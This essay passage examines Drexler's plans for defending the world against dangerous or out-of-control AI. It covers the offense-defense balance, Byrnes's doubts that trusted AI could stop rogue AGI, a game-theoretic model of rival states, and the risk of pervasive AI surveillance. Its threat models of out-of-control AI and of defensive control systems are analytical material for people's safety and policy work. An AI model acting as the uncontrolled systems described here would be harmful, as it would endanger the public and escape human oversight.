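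In other fields the attacker has an advantage. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that defenders must secure many weaknesses, while an attacker needs only one. If a country has 100 vital facilities and each has an independent 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them resist is 37%. Defenders are also often slower. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, from the campaign group PauseAI, notes that installing a software fix everywhere takes longer than attacking the systems that don't have it yet.

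Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AI would often fail to stop dangerous AI, partly because people wouldn't trust it enough. This is awkward for Drexler, because officials who have arranged everything so that they need not trust their systems will want to approve each defensive action, while the attacker doesn't have to wait for approval. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The extreme measures he thinks might be necessary include a massive defence system, which is fairly close to what Drexler wants.

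Time is the most serious problem. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects the necessary abilities to arrive in a particular order, because each depends on earlier ones:

1. software with proofs that it is secure
2. ways for rivals to verify selected facts about each other's weapons without revealing everything
3. an enormous increase in manufacturing capacity
4. rapid design and use of new systems on a large scale
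5. defensive systems in overwhelming numbers

The defences meant to answer Yudkowsky come last in the sequence. Drexler notes that fast progress in AI could shorten the sequence, but it could also bring the dangerous systems sooner. The first step, secure software, would be useful by itself because it would strengthen the isolation the ministry relies on, but it would not stop someone from building a dangerous system on their own computers.

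The plan also needs rival states to cooperate. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives illustrative payoffs for two states. Each gets 95 if both choose defensive stability. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, each may gain or lose about 100. He thinks informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, and that actual states don't because they consider stable defence impossible.

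Another obstacle seems to follow from his own numbers. If both states try to dominate and each is equally likely to win, the average value to each is zero. Each state then does better by trying to dominate, because it gets 100 instead of 95 if the other cooperates and an average of zero instead of −100 if the other tries to dominate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the states need verification to trust each other. Suppose each state has a chance *v* of detecting the other's attempt in time to respond in kind. Trying to dominate a cooperative rival is then worth 100(1 − *v*), which is less than 95 if *v* is above 5%. On these figures, even poor verification would be enough. But if a government valued victory at 1,000 and defeat still at −100, even the gamble that follows detection would be worth 450 on average. Because that is more than 95, no amount of verification would make cooperation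 its better choice.

Drexler recognises that his payoffs may undervalue the pleasure of defeating an enemy. He also lists lack of trust and institutional inertia among the obstacles, and proposes that a state which understands the benefits of defensive stability should press its rival to accept it. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* allows for states to compete at first and change course late. This is politically more realistic than an immediate agreement, but it leaves less time to build the defences. *Don't Bet the Future* warns that a state which believes it is losing the race might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

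A defence that can stop any dangerous project would also give its owners great power. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler claims that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and suggests that it could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene to prevent an engineered pandemic. He admits that this "immediately suggests dystopian prospects", and says that realistic ways to govern such power will themselves need advanced AI. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says that he has left underexplored how a world of highly capable AI could fail. A government could use the same kind of monitoring to find and stop its political opponents, even if every AI system involved worked as its owners intended.
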